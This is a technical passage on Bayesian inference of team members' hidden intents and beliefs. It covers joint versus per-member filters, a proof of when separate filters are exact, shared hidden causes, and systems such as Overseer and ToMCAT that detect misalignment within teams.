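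*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) proves that this method eventually predicts behaviour correctly if the mental state is fixed, the true one is on the list and every entry starts with a probability above zero. It may still fail to identify the mental state, since two candidates may behave identically from some point on. The paper also describes a simple case in which the method breaks down, where one type of player always chooses action A, another always chooses B, and the player's type is drawn afresh at each step. Once both actions have occurred, each type has a score of zero, and normalising divides zero by zero. Giving every action at least a small probability, as a softmax policy does, prevents the division by zero but not the slow recovery, while allowing for switches between mental states fixes both problems.

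Fixed states remain a common choice. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, assume that a person cooking with a robot never changes the intended dish. Each dish can be made in several ways, so they give each dish a set of policies and average the probability of the observed action across the set, with equal weights at every step. In effect, this assumes that the cook may choose a different method at every step, so having followed one method so far does not make its next step more probable. Treating each pair of dish and method as a separate hidden value would keep that information, but there would be more hidden values to track.

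### The 2021 healthcare coach

The surgery study by Seo and colleagues applied the fixed-state version to two simulated tasks. The observer knew each member's policy and could see the task state and the actions. It scored the possible mental states for each member, chose the most probable one for each, and reported a misalignment if the chosen states differed.

In the protamine task, the surgeon always expected a gradual dose, and the trainee had a 0.5 chance of holding the false belief. When the surgeon asked for the drug, the observer detected 76.8 percent of the misaligned cases (its *recall*). Its accuracy of 66.3 percent implies that it also raised false alarms in about 65 of the 145 operations with no misalignment. Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake, but more than a third of the warnings would have been mistaken, and staff might stop heeding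 them.

In 31 operations the trainee gave the whole dose at once and the patient happened not to react. With the complete records, the observer could point out these near misses afterwards.

In the other task, a scrub nurse, who stays in the sterile area around the patient, asks a circulating nurse to fetch more sutures or a replacement scalpel. The sutures are in a cabinet in the operating room and the scalpels are in the room next door. The observer can tell that the scrub nurse has asked for something but not what, so it has to infer both what the scrub nurse wants and what the circulating nurse has understood. If a scalpel has fallen out of the sterile area, the scrub nurse is more likely to have asked for a new one. The circulating nurse's route shows where they think the item is.

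Of 300 simulated runs, 271 included a request. Using two steps before the request and five after it, the observer detected 75.9 percent of misalignments. With the full sequences, which averaged about 30 steps, it detected 98.5 percent. Seo and colleagues give no false-alarm figures for this task. Detection rates alone are not enough to judge a detector, because one that always reported a misalignment would reach 100 percent.

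The reporting rule is simple, but it discards the probabilities the filter computes. A trainee with a 51 percent chance of a false belief triggers the same warning as one with a 99 percent chance. The rule also works only for tasks where everyone should have the same understanding. In the flood rescue, it would raise an alarm whenever the members sensibly divided the city hall and the campsite between them.

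Both results come from favourable conditions, because the observer used the same policies that had generated the behaviour. In Socratic, Seo and colleagues later had to use policies learned from recordings.

### Whether the estimate includes the current action

Papers define "the estimate at time t" differently. In the flood system, it uses the task states up to step t but the actions only up to step t−1. This suits a coach that has to decide, before the members act, whether to speak. Once the coach has spoken, the update changes, because advice can change an intent. Ghose and colleagues, Kılınç and colleagues, and Seo and Unhelkar (in BTIL) include the newest observation. In BTIL, the calculation starts from b_i(j) × π_i(a_i^0 | s^0, j) instead of b_i(j) alone. The flood paper contains both conventions, since its appendix describes a version of BTIL that includes the current action.

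The two conventions correspond to two columns of the bridge table, which are both correct but give estimates for different times. After the firefighter's first move, the estimate that includes the action is 0.727 and refers to the moment of that move. The estimate carried forward is 0.682 and refers to the next step, before the firefighter acts again.

A programmer who starts from the BTIL formula and then applies the flood update to the same first action mistakenly counts that action twice, and carries forward an estimate of 0.80 instead of 0.68. Comparisons between published accuracy figures also need to account for whether each estimate includes the current action, because including it adds one more piece of evidence about the intent being estimated.

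### Cost and numerical precision

For each new mental state, the update sums one term per previous mental state, so a step takes about |X|² multiplications, where |X| is the number of possible mental states. With the four intents in the flood rescue, that is 16 multiplications per step and 480 over the 30-step task, and the update avoids enumerating all 4^30 possible histories. If the mental state never changes, each step takes only |X| multiplications.

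The |X|² multiplications become a problem when the list of states is long. For a rescuer's beliefs about which of 26 areas they have searched, |X| is about 67 million, so a full update would take about 4.5 quadrillion multiplications. Most of those transitions are impossible, because a person can search or forget only a few areas at once. Skipping them saves many multiplications, but the list still has about 67 million states.

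Without normalisation, the filter's numbers also eventually become too small for a computer to store accurately, because each step multiplies them by probabilities below 1. If they halve at each step, then after a little over 1,000 steps they fall below 10^−308, roughly the smallest number that the usual format stores at full precision. Thirty steps of flood rescue are too few to reach this limit, but the highway recordings, at 25 frames per second, would reach it in about 41 seconds.

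The usual remedy is to *rescale*, which means normalising at every step. In the bridge example, the observer divides by totals of 0.55, 0.64, 0.31 and 0.45. Each total is the probability of the corresponding move under the model, calculated before the move happened. Their product, about 0.049, is the probability of the whole sequence of moves, which researchers can use to compare behaviour models.

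The alternative is to store logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. For a fixed mental state, nothing more is necessary until the end. When the state can change, the update also has to add probabilities, and converting very negative logarithms back into ordinary numbers would bring the original problem back. Programmers avoid this by subtracting the largest logarithm, m, from all the others first:

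log Σ_k exp(v_k) = m + log Σ_k exp(v_k − m)

Here v_k is the logarithm of the k-th term in the sum. The largest term becomes exp(0) = 1, so the total cannot round to zero, and any term that does round to zero is too small to affect the result.

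## When one filter per member is exact

Under six conditions, *separate filters*, one for each team member, give exactly the same probabilities as a *joint filter*, which keeps one distribution over every combination of the members' mental states. Separate filters need far less computation. The joint filter is the more cautious choice because the separate update for one member assumes that the teammates' current actions give the observer no new information about that member's mental state. Alice and Rob watch each other and adjust, so learning that Rob wants the top-left box would seem to reveal something about Alice as well.

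### The joint filter and two cheaper versions

BTIL used a joint filter when Seo and Unhelkar published it in 2022. Let F(t, j_1, ..., j_n) be proportional to the probability that member 1 is in mental state j_1 at step t, member 2 in j_2, and so on. Then

F(t, j_1, ..., j_n) = Σ_{k_1, ..., k_n} F(t−1, k_1, ..., k_n) × T_s(s^t | s^(t−1), a^(t−1)) × Π_i [T_i(j_i | k_i, s^(t−1), a^(t−1), s^t) × π_i(a_i^t | s^t, j_i)]

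The sum runs over every combination of old mental states, and Π_i is the product of the bracketed expression over all members. The calculation starts from F(0, j_1, ..., j_n) = Π_i [b_i(j_i) × π_i(a_i^0 | s^0, j_i)]. This version includes the newest action in the estimate.

If each of n team members has |X| possible mental states, the team has |X|^n combinations. For each combination at the current step, the filter sums over every combination at the previous step, which makes |X|^(2n) terms per step and h|X|^(2n) for a task of h steps. If a firefighter, a police officer and a medic have five possible intents each, the team has 125 combinations, and each step has 125 × 125 = 15,625 terms.

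In the appendix to their 2023 flood paper, Seo and colleagues replaced this calculation with one small filter per member:

F_i(t, j) ∝ π_i(a_i^t | s^t, j) × Σ_k F_i(t−1, k) × T_i(j | k, s^(t−1), a^(t−1), s^t)

Each member now needs |X|² terms per step, so the whole task takes nh|X|² terms. The team of three needs 3 × 25 = 75 terms per step.

*Factorial Hidden Markov Models* (Ghahramani and Jordan, 1997) gives a middle option, which keeps the joint distribution but updates it one member at a time. The paper's models have several hidden sequences that change separately but together produce a single stream of observations, such as the sound of several people talking at once. For the rescue team, the procedure starts with a table of probabilities for the 125 combinations of old intents. To replace the medic's old intent with the new one, it sums over the medic's five old intents for each combination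 of the firefighter's old intent, the officer's old intent and the medic's new intent. That takes 125 × 5 = 625 terms. The procedure does the same for the officer and the firefighter, for a total of 1,875 terms, then weights each combination by the probability of the team's actions. In general, the sums take n|X|^(n+1) terms per time step.

| Members, with five intents each | Joint filter | Joint filter, one member at a time | Separate filters |
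|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 | 250 | 50 |
| 3 | 15,625 | 1,875 | 75 |
| 6 | 244,140,625 | 468,750 | 150 |

Updating one member at a time gives the same result as the full joint calculation, as long as each member's new mental state doesn't depend on any teammate's hidden state. This holds even if the members' mental states are statistically dependent. But the method still has to store all |X|^n combinations of mental states, so the memory it needs also grows exponentially with the size of the team.

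For a live coach and a team of three, the reduction hardly matters, because a computer can calculate 15,625 terms in a tiny fraction of a second. It matters more when each member has more possible mental states. With 15 combinations of intent and trust per member, a joint filter for three members needs more than 11 million terms per step, compared with 675 for separate filters. Learning also takes a lot of computation, because BTIL passes over all the recordings many times. Seo and colleagues trained on up to 500 recordings per task. The Movers recordings averaged about 95 steps, with four possible intents per agent, so a single forward pass over 500 of them takes about 12 million terms with a joint filter and 1.5 million with separate ones.

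### The premises and the proof

The 2023 appendix justifies the split in one line, by appeal to conditional independence. Two unknown quantities are *conditionally independent* given some evidence if, for someone who already has that evidence, learning one of them would not change the probabilities of the other. Their joint probability is then the product of their separate probabilities. The claim is that the members' mental states are conditionally independent given all the task states and actions so far. It follows from six premises:

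1. The members' starting mental states are independent given the first task state.
2. Each member's new mental state depends only on that member's own old mental state and on things the observer sees. Any remaining randomness is separate for each member.
3. Each member's action depends only on that member's own mental state and the task state, again with separate randomness.
4. Mental states affect the task only through the members' actions.
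5. The observer sees every task state and every action.
6. The observer knows each member's behaviour model.

The proof is by induction. The joint distribution is a product at step 0, and if it is a product at one step, it is also a product at the next.

Because the members' starting mental states are independent, their joint distribution at step 0 is the product of the b_i. Observing each member's first action multiplies this distribution by π_i(a_i^0 | s^0, j_i), which involves no other member's mental state, so the result is still a product with one factor per member.

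Now suppose that F(t−1, k_1, ..., k_n) is proportional to F_1(t−1, k_1) × ... × F_n(t−1, k_n), and put this into the joint update. Because mental states do not affect the task directly, the factor T_s cancels, as it did for a single member. Each remaining factor contains the mental state of only one member. A sum over all combinations of such a product can be split up. For two members,

Σ_{k_1} Σ_{k_2} A(k_1) × B(k_2) = [Σ_{k_1} A(k_1)] × [Σ_{k_2} B(k_2)]

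This is ordinary multiplying out of brackets, read backwards. Applied to the joint update, it gives

F(t, j_1, ..., j_n) ∝ Π_i [π_i(a_i^t | s^t, j_i) × Σ_{k_i} F_i(t−1, k_i) × T_i(j_i | k_i, s^(t−1), a^(t−1), s^t)]

The expression in square brackets is the separate update for member i. The total over all combinations is also the product of the members' totals, so the observer can normalise each filter on its own, which completes the proof.

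The same argument applies to the flood system's estimates, which leave out the newest action, because removing the last π_i from each bracket still leaves a product. The proof also supplies the missing step in the derivation of the one-member update. If the mental states are independent given the history, and each action depends only on its own member's mental state, then knowing what the firefighter intends cannot help predict the officer's current action.

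In a small example with invented numbers, the two calculations give the same result. The observer thinks the firefighter's target is equally likely to be either bridge, and that the officer's is bridge 1 with probability 0.7 and bridge 2 with probability 0.3. Both choose their steps as in the earlier bridge example, so a step towards bridge 1 has probability 0.8 if bridge 1 is the target and 0.3 if bridge 2 is. The firefighter now steps towards bridge 1 and the officer towards bridge 2.

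| Firefighter's target | Officer's target | Weight in the joint filter | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1 | Bridge 1 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0560 | 0.291 |
| Bridge 1 | Bridge 2 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0840 | 0.436 |
| Bridge 2 | Bridge 1 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0210 | 0.109 |
| Bridge 2 | Bridge 2 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0315 | 0.164 |

Separate filters give the firefighter a probability of 0.727 for bridge 1 and the officer 0.400. Multiplying these gives 0.291, which matches the first row, and the other three rows match in the same way. The observer can therefore still answer questions about the whole team. For example, the probability that the two are heading for different bridges is 0.436 + 0.109 = 0.545. The most probable combination pairs each member's most probable target, which is not always true when mental states are dependent.

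The backward pass splits for the same reason. It starts at 1 for every combination, which is a product of 1s, and each step backwards multiplies and sums the same kinds of factor. The version of BTIL that needs less computation therefore gives the same probabilities as the original for each member's past intents. During learning, BTIL uses averages over its uncertain policies and transition rules. Unlike ordinary probabilities, these averages do not add up to 1, but the split is still exact because the proof only rearranges sums and products.

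Separate filters also have a practical advantage when a member takes an action that has probability zero under the model. In a joint filter, if the officer's action has probability zero under all of the officer's intents, every combination for the whole team gets a weight of zero. With separate filters, only the officer's estimate fails. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, handle this case by skipping the weighting for that player and only moving the old probabilities forward. They note that other rules are possible.

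### Influence that passes through visible actions

The premises allow the members to influence each other. Rob's actions can change Alice's mind as strongly as we like, because the joint action is an input to her transition rule. This influence makes their intents dependent only for someone who did not watch the game.

Suppose Rob is equally likely to want the top-left or the bottom-left box, and he steps towards the one he wants with probability 0.9. Alice watches his step. Whatever she wanted before, she now chooses the box he stepped towards with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2.

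Someone who missed Rob's step would assign a probability of 0.5 to Alice wanting each box. If Rob then told this person that he wanted the top-left box, the probability that Alice also wants it would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so their intents are dependent.

The observer saw Rob step towards the top-left box. It estimates a probability of 0.9 that Rob wants that box and 0.8 that Alice does. If Rob confirmed that he wanted it, Alice's probability would stay at 0.8, because she reacted to his step and had no other access to his intent, and the observer has already taken the step into account.

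The filters are therefore separate only in that Alice's does not use the observer's estimate of Rob's intent. It still uses Rob's actions. Without them, it would not include the reason she changed her mind and would leave her probability at 0.5.

*Optimal decentralized control of coupled subsystems with control sharing* (Mahajan, 2011) describes the same situation in a communication network, where two devices share a radio channel and each can store one data packet. Each device sees whether the other transmits but not whether the other has a packet waiting. If only one transmits, its packet gets through and leaves the store. If both transmit, the packets collide and both devices keep them. Whether one device still has its packet depends directly on what the other did, but the contents of the two stores are independent given the record of transmissions. Mahajan proves this independence for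 any number of subsystems that affect each other only through visible actions and whose starting states are independent given the first shared state.

Mahajan's result covers the whole history of each hidden state and allows a controller's action to depend on all its own current and past hidden states, so the split does not depend on the Markov property. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) makes a similar point with a model of a firm and its inspector. It treats each player's fixed type and private record of past actions as one hidden state, and the same proof still works. In a rescue team, a firefighter who becomes hesitant after changing targets three times does not make the officer's intent depend on the firefighter's. However, the firefighter's own filter has to track the earlier changes, which makes it larger.

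Separate filters can stay exact even when members act to be understood. Vasal and colleagues study games in which players know their own hidden type, see each other's actions and may choose an action partly because of what it reveals. They show that the public estimate of the players' types is a product of one estimate per player, whatever strategies the players use. For example, the firefighter might take a conspicuous route to show the officer where to go, and separate filters would still be exact if the observer's model of the firefighter allows for this.

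### How a real team can break the premises

A phone call before the observer starts watching can make the starting intents dependent. Suppose the firefighter and the officer agree to meet at one of two bridges, and the observer does not hear which. Each bridge still has a probability of 0.5 for each of them, but only the two combinations in which they choose the same bridge are possible. *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* (2018) covers players whose hidden states may be dependent from the start, and keeps a single joint distribution over those states. A common reason that is visible in the first task state does not by itself cause this dependence. If one bridge has obviously collapsed beyond repair, both starting distributions can account for this, and the remaining uncertainty may still be independent.

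During the task, a radio channel that the observer cannot hear has a similar effect. If the firefighter says "I'm going to the campsite instead" and the officer changes plans in response, the officer's new intent depends directly on the firefighter's hidden one. Ghahramani and Jordan call such links couplings. The officer's transition rule must then include the firefighter's old intent as an input, so with five intents each, the table for a given situation grows from 25 entries to 125. This problem does not arise when the simulated rescuers in the flood task change targets after seeing where a teammate is, because the observer sees that position too.

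When the observer also coaches the team, its advice need not make the members' intents dependent either, because it knows what it recommended. Seo and colleagues assume that each member accepts a recommendation with a fixed probability. One filter per member remains exact if the members decide separately, but their new intents become dependent if they glance at each other and either both follow the advice or both ignore it.

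Actions can also depend directly on a teammate's mental state. For example, Rob might look at a box, Alice might follow his gaze, and both might then step towards it at the same time. If the recording contains positions but not gaze, Alice's step is evidence about what Rob wants, but a filter that interprets his intent using only his own policy does not use this evidence. Recording gaze as an earlier action could make one filter per member exact again.

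Hidden capabilities violate the premise that mental states affect the task only through actions. Suppose Alice and Rob each have a 0.8 probability of being able to lift their end of a box, independently of each other. They both try, and the box stays on the ground. At least one of them must be unable to lift their end, so the probability that Alice is unable rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / 0.36 ≈ 0.56. If the observer then learns that Rob is unable, that explains the failure, and the probability that Alice is unable falls back to 0.2. If it learns that Rob is able, that probability rises to 1. Two independent causes become dependent once someone observes their shared effect, a pattern statisticians call *explaining away*.

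The premise that the observer sees everything can fail if a camera has a blind spot. If the camera misses Rob's step in the example above, Rob's and Alice's intents are dependent again, as they were for the person who did not watch. This happens because Alice reacted to the step. If she had been unable to see Rob or learn what he did in some other way, missing the step would have made the observer less certain about Rob without making their intents dependent. Only the observer has to see everything, so the members themselves may see less.

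Finally, the observer may not know the right behaviour model. Perhaps one instructor taught both rescuers the same rule, either to visit the nearest site first or to start with the largest group of people, and the observer doesn't know which. When the firefighter walks past the city hall, where only one person is waiting, the observer learns something about the rule and therefore about the officer's next move. If the two had trained under unrelated instructors, the observer's uncertainties about their rules would be independent. Separate filters would still be exact, but each would have to track the member's unknown rule as well as the intent.

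When a premise fails, the observer can keep the joint distribution, add the shared cause to the model as another hidden variable, or accept separate filters as an approximation. The choice depends partly on what the observer needs to know. In the phone call example, separate filters start with the right probabilities for each rescuer but give a probability of 0.5 that the two are heading for different bridges, which is impossible. This would mislead a coach looking for misalignment before anyone had moved.

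### Several hidden factors in one person

The same shortcut generally fails for one person with several hidden factors, such as an intent and a level of fatigue, if each factor gets its own small filter. This is because, in the *Factorial Agent Markov Model*, or FAMM, the person takes only one action at a time, and the probability of that action, π(a | s, x), can depend on all the factors.

Orlov-Savko and colleagues test the model on a simulated first responder who collects first-aid kits in an area with radioactive patches. One hidden factor is whether the responder considers the task urgent. If so, the responder ignores the radioactivity, and otherwise tries to avoid it. The other is fatigue, which has three levels and sets how random the softmax policy is, so a tired responder makes more poor choices.

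Suppose the responder walks into a radioactive patch. The responder may think the task is urgent, or may be tired and have made a mistake. The following table uses invented probabilities and only two levels of fatigue. All four combinations of urgency and fatigue start with a probability of 0.25.

| Urgent? | Tired? | Probability of entering the patch | Share after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.80 | 0.485 |
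| Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 0.303 |
| No | No | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 | 0.182 |

The probability that the task seems urgent is now 0.485 + 0.303 = 0.79. Learning that the responder was rested would raise it to 0.94, and learning that the responder was tired would lower it to 0.63. The two factors, which were independent before the step, are now dependent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would give "urgent and tired" a probability of 0.38 instead of the correct 0.30.

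The proof fails here where it splits the sum, because the policy factor contains both urgency and fatigue, which can't be put into separate brackets. FAMM's forward pass therefore covers every combination of factor values, and the number of terms it computes per step grows with the square of the number of combinations. Updating one factor at a time still reduces this number if the factors change separately. With five intents and three levels of trust, it takes 15 × (5 + 3) = 120 terms per step instead of 15 × 15 = 225.

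Listing the factors separately helped the model learn. Orlov-Savko and colleagues trained FAMM on 100 simulated recordings, a quarter of them labelled, with factors that changed during the task. Its error in decoding the hidden factors in new recordings was 0.23, compared with 0.75 for a model that treated each combination of factors as a value of one variable. In a harder version, in which the responder could also send a drone but did so only when they trusted it, FAMM's error was 0.34 and the other model's was 0.69. These gains cannot come from splitting the filter, because FAMM does not split it. All the data came from simulations, so the results do not show how well the model would separate fatigue from urgency in real people.

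Ghahramani and Jordan describe an exception in their own models, in which each hidden variable affects a different aspect of the observation, so the variables stay independent and the filter can be split. The exception can apply whether the variables belong to one person or to several. A team's joint action naturally fits because it consists of one action per member. One person's behaviour could also fit, if the direction of each step depended only on the intended destination and its speed only on fatigue. In practice, a tired person may also take wrong turns, and someone in a hurry walks faster.

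## Hidden causes that team members share

In the phone call example, the observer knows that the firefighter and the officer have agreed on a bridge, but not which one. Separate filters initially assign a probability of 0.5 to the two heading for different bridges, when the true probability is zero.

The agreement also makes each rescuer's steps evidence about the other's target. Suppose the firefighter steps towards bridge 1. This step again has probability 0.8 if bridge 1 is the target and 0.3 if bridge 2 is. The joint filter raises the probability of bridge 1 from 0.5 to 0.73 for both rescuers, while separate filters raise it for the firefighter but leave it at 0.5 for the officer.

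The error shrinks as both rescuers keep moving. In the following table, both walk towards bridge 1 and neither changes target.

| Steps taken by each | Bridge 1, joint filter | Bridge 1 for each rescuer, separate filters | Different bridges, separate filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The joint filter learns twice as fast here because it uses both rescuers' steps to estimate the same hidden cause. Separate filters are therefore worst at the start, when a warning about misalignment would save the most time.

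### Adding the shared cause to the model

The phone agreement is a *shared hidden cause*, something the observer cannot see that influences more than one member's mental state or actions. A commander's order or a mistake on a map that both rescuers carry could also be a shared hidden cause.

If the observer can list the possible causes, it does not need a full joint filter. Let c be the shared cause, in this case the agreed bridge, and let D be everything the observer has seen. For someone who knew c, the members' mental states would be independent, so

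p(x_1, ..., x_n | D) = Σ_c p(c | D) × Π_i p(x_i | c, D)

For each value of c, the observer runs a separate filter for each member and keeps a probability p(c | D). Each filter's total before normalisation is the probability of that member's latest action under that value of c. The observer multiplies each p(c | D) by the totals for that value, then normalises over c. For the firefighter's first step, the totals are 0.8 and 0.3, which gives the same 0.73 as the joint filter.

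For three members with five intents each and four possible agreements, this takes about 4 × 75 = 300 terms per step, compared with 15,625 for the full joint filter. However, it is exact only if the agreement c stays fixed. If the team can make a new agreement, knowing the latest one does not make the members independent, because they may still be acting on an earlier agreement that the observer doesn't know.

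### A prior that teammates agree

A stronger assumption is that team members are always carrying out the same joint plan. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, use it in Overseer, a program that monitors a team of software agents whose task is to evacuate civilians. The team has 11 to 20 agents, including eight simulated helicopter pilots and a route planner. Overseer only overhears the agents' routine messages, about 100 per run, and has no access to their actions. On average, the agents change plans 20 times for every message.

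The first version of Overseer had a separate filter for each agent, whose hidden state was the plan the agent was carrying out. The filter treated a message announcing the start or end of a plan as certain evidence. Between messages, it assumed that a plan with an average duration of d time steps would end at each step with probability 1 − e^(−1/d). Real durations varied too much for this to work well. Flying a leg of the route, for example, took anywhere from 15 seconds to almost two minutes. The average accuracy of this version was below 4 percent.

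Kaminka and colleagues then added *coherence*, the assumption that members agree on their joint plan. When one transport helicopter announces that it has started the transport operation, Overseer infers that the other transport helicopters have too. It also infers that the escorts have started escorting, because the two operations belong to the same stage of the mission. Coherent members can therefore do different things; in the flood rescue, a joint plan could send the firefighter to the campsite and the officer to the city hall.

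Coherence also removes most of the computation. With M plans and N agents, the number of possible combinations grows as M^N, but the number of coherent ones grows only in proportion to M. The evacuation has about 40 team plans, so 11 agents could have about 4 × 10^17 combinations, of which about 40 are coherent. Overseer's algorithm, YOYO*, stores one copy of the plan library for the whole team instead of one per agent. An update takes time proportional to M when there is no message and to M + N when one agent sends a message. Linking separate filters to enforce coherence would take time at least proportional to MN².

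Kaminka and colleagues measured accuracy in ten runs by checking 22 to 45 times per run whether Overseer's most likely hypothesis was correct. Coherence alone, with ties broken at random, raised accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points. The full system also used the average durations and predictions of when the team would communicate. These predictions let Overseer use silence as evidence. If some member always announces the end of a flight, Overseer can infer that the team is still flying as long as no announcement has arrived. The full system's accuracy ranged from 72 to 97 percent and averaged 84 percent. Five people new to the task averaged about 60 percent when they read the same messages, while an expert, the paper's first author, did about as well as Overseer.

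These agents suit the method unusually well because their software is designed to keep them on the same joint plan and to announce important changes. Two rescuers who have never planned together have no such mechanism. YOYO* also cannot represent two members of the same subteam carrying out different joint plans, although additional checks let it detect many such failures.

### A joint plan above the individual ones

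*Probabilistic Plan Recognition in Multiagent Systems* (Saria and Mahadevan, 2004) treats the joint plan as a separate hidden variable. The model is a hierarchy in which each policy selects those below it. In the paper's football example, the policy for attacking selects a series of passes, and each pass selects a policy for each of two players, one to kick the ball and the other to receive it. Below that level, the players choose their movements independently.

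A joint plan can also make members' intents differ. In Saria and Mahadevan's simulated laboratory, two people leave through one of two doors, and they plan to leave either together or separately. If they plan to leave separately, seeing one walk to the left door makes it more likely that the other wants the right door. A prior that favours identical intents would wrongly raise the probability that the other also wants the left door.

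The model also needs a rule for when a joint plan ends:

- Under T_all, the plan ends when every member has finished their part, and anyone who finishes early waits. This suits two rescuers meeting at a bridge.
- Under T_any, the plan ends as soon as one member finishes, and everyone then gets a new policy. This suits two rescuers looking for the same missing person.

The rule affects what the observer should infer. Under T_any, when the firefighter finds the missing person, the officer's intent probably changes too, even before the officer acts. Under T_all, the firefighter can reach the bridge without the officer's intent changing.

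If the observer knows the task state and when every policy started and ended, the joint distribution simplifies to a chain of probabilities for the joint policies, with a separate branch for each member. The observer can use the start times to tell which joint plan each member's current policy came from, even when agreements change. The average time per update then grows in proportion to the number of members under T_all and slightly faster under T_any, instead of exponentially.

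An observer rarely knows when a private plan began. Saria and Mahadevan therefore sample possible task states and end times using a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter, which combines random sampling with exact calculation. In the laboratory simulation, 500 samples gave results similar to exact inference. Saria and Mahadevan set the behaviour model by hand and reported only a few example trajectories of 15 steps, so the experiment does not show how often the method would identify a real team's plan.

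### ToMCAT and the swapped legend

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021) tested a program called ToMCAT on human teams. ToMCAT has a hidden variable for the team as well as for each member. In the test, three players have 15 minutes to find and treat victims in a collapsed office building in Minecraft. They can act as medics, engineers or search specialists. They talk over voice chat and can leave numbered markers to tell each other what is in a room. Before the mission, each player sees one of two legends for the markers.

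| Marker | Legend A | Legend B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No victim | Regular victim |
| 2 | Regular victim | No victim |
| 3 | Critical victim | Critical victim |

Two players get legend A and one gets legend B, and nobody tells them that their legends may differ. A player with legend B might see marker 2 outside a room and walk past a victim. ToMCAT has to infer which player has legend B. The experimenters know who has it, so they can check ToMCAT's estimate.

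The model has four kinds of hidden variable:

- O_i is the legend that player i received.
- T is the legend the team has adopted.
- P_i is whether player i is currently aware of a nearby victim.
- The assignment variable is which of the three players received legend B.

The evidence consists of the victims in each player's field of view and the markers each player places. The model excludes marker 3, which means the same in both legends. In the model, players notice every victim on their screen and remain aware of it for about five seconds on average. The probability that a player chooses marker 1 instead of marker 2 depends on P_i, O_i and T. Each of these has two possible values, so there are eight probabilities, one for each combination. Soares and colleagues learned them from recorded missions and used the same ones for all players.

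T is a shared hidden cause because it affects every player's markers. Including T lets the model represent a player who received legend B but follows legend A because the team settled on it. T also makes the estimates of which legend each player received depend on each other. If player 1 marks a victim with marker 2, either player 1 received legend A or the team has adopted legend A. If the team has adopted it, player 2's markers reveal less about which legend player 2 received.

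In one mission, ToMCAT first attributed such a marker to the team's legend and moved its estimate of player 1's own legend in the wrong direction. It corrected the estimate as player 1 kept following legend A. Meanwhile, player 3's markers followed legend B, and ToMCAT quickly identified player 3 as the one with the different legend.

The rule that exactly one player has legend B also links the players. In an invented example that leaves out T, each player starts with a probability of 1/3 of having legend B, and player 1 places a marker that is four times as likely under B as under A. Player 1's probability rises to 0.67, and the other two players' probabilities should each fall to 0.17. Separate filters would leave those two at 0.33, so the three probabilities would add up to 1.33 instead of 1.

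ToMCAT applies this rule more loosely. It gives each player an independent starting probability of 0.5 for each legend. When a combination breaks the rule, such as one in which two players have legend B, ToMCAT divides that combination's probability equally among the three possible assignments. In the example, this gives 0.43 for player 1 and 0.28 for each of the others. The most probable player is the same as under the strict rule, but the estimate is less confident than the evidence justifies.

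Soares and colleagues tested ToMCAT on 52 missions using five-fold cross-validation, training it on four fifths of the missions, testing it on the rest and repeating until every mission had been in the test set. ToMCAT identified the player with legend B with an accuracy of 0.65 ± 0.17, compared with 0.33 for guessing. On 12 further missions, its accuracy was 0.41. Human observers who also knew that only one player had a different legend scored 0.33 on those 12, no better than guessing.

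The second result is weak evidence that ToMCAT is better than people. Over 12 missions, the scores correspond to about five correct answers for ToMCAT and four for people, and someone guessing would get at least five right more than a third of the time. The comparison also used estimates from 13 minutes into a 15-minute mission, when a correction could no longer help much. In some missions, though, ToMCAT gave one answer a high probability much earlier, in one case after about 200 seconds.

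Most of the mistakes happened when players rarely used markers or used them in ways the model did not account for. One player put marker 2 at rooms with rubble to clear. Because no victims were nearby, ToMCAT counted these markers as evidence for legend B. Players also sometimes placed the wrong marker and immediately replaced it, and they may not have noticed every victim on their screen. ToMCAT did not use the voice chat, where players could have discovered that their legends differed. It also treated T as fixed, so it could not represent a team switching legends after such a discovery.

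These tests check only which legend each player received, not whether ToMCAT was right about T. One way to check a team-level variable is to ask the members. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), a dataset of human collaboration, separately labels what a participant thought the team was trying to do, what their partner intended or understood, and what they were doing themselves. One of the partner labels marks a misunderstanding that left the two unaligned. Each label still gives only one person's view of the team, and two people with different goals may each think the other shares theirs.

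### When assumed agreement hides misalignment

The coherence assumption improves estimates when a team is working together, but a coach also needs to know when it isn't. Kaminka and Tambe (2011), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, studied this problem with three simulated helicopter pilots, a scout and two attackers. They fly together to a waypoint, where the attackers should land while the scout flies ahead. A pilot whose sensor misses the waypoint keeps following the old plan. This is easy to see in an attacker, which fails to land, but harder to see in the scout, which keeps flying under both plans.

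Kaminka and Tambe had one attacker monitor the team and always choose the explanation with the most agreement. There are eight combinations of working and failed sensors, and in six of them the pilots end up following different plans. The attacker detected four of these six. It missed the two in which only the scout noticed the waypoint or only the scout failed to notice it. Both times, the scout's flight was consistent with the attackers' plan, so the monitoring attacker concluded that everyone agreed.

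The attacker raised no false alarms, and Kaminka and Tambe prove that this rule never will, provided each pilot's true plan is always among the possible explanations. When the pilots agree, at least one possible explanation has full agreement, so the rule always chooses an explanation with full agreement. The opposite rule, choosing the explanation with the least agreement, never misses a disagreement, but it raised an alarm in all eight cases, including the two in which the pilots agreed. No fixed rule based only on the amount of agreement can avoid both kinds of error, because a team that agrees and a team that disagrees can behave in the same way.

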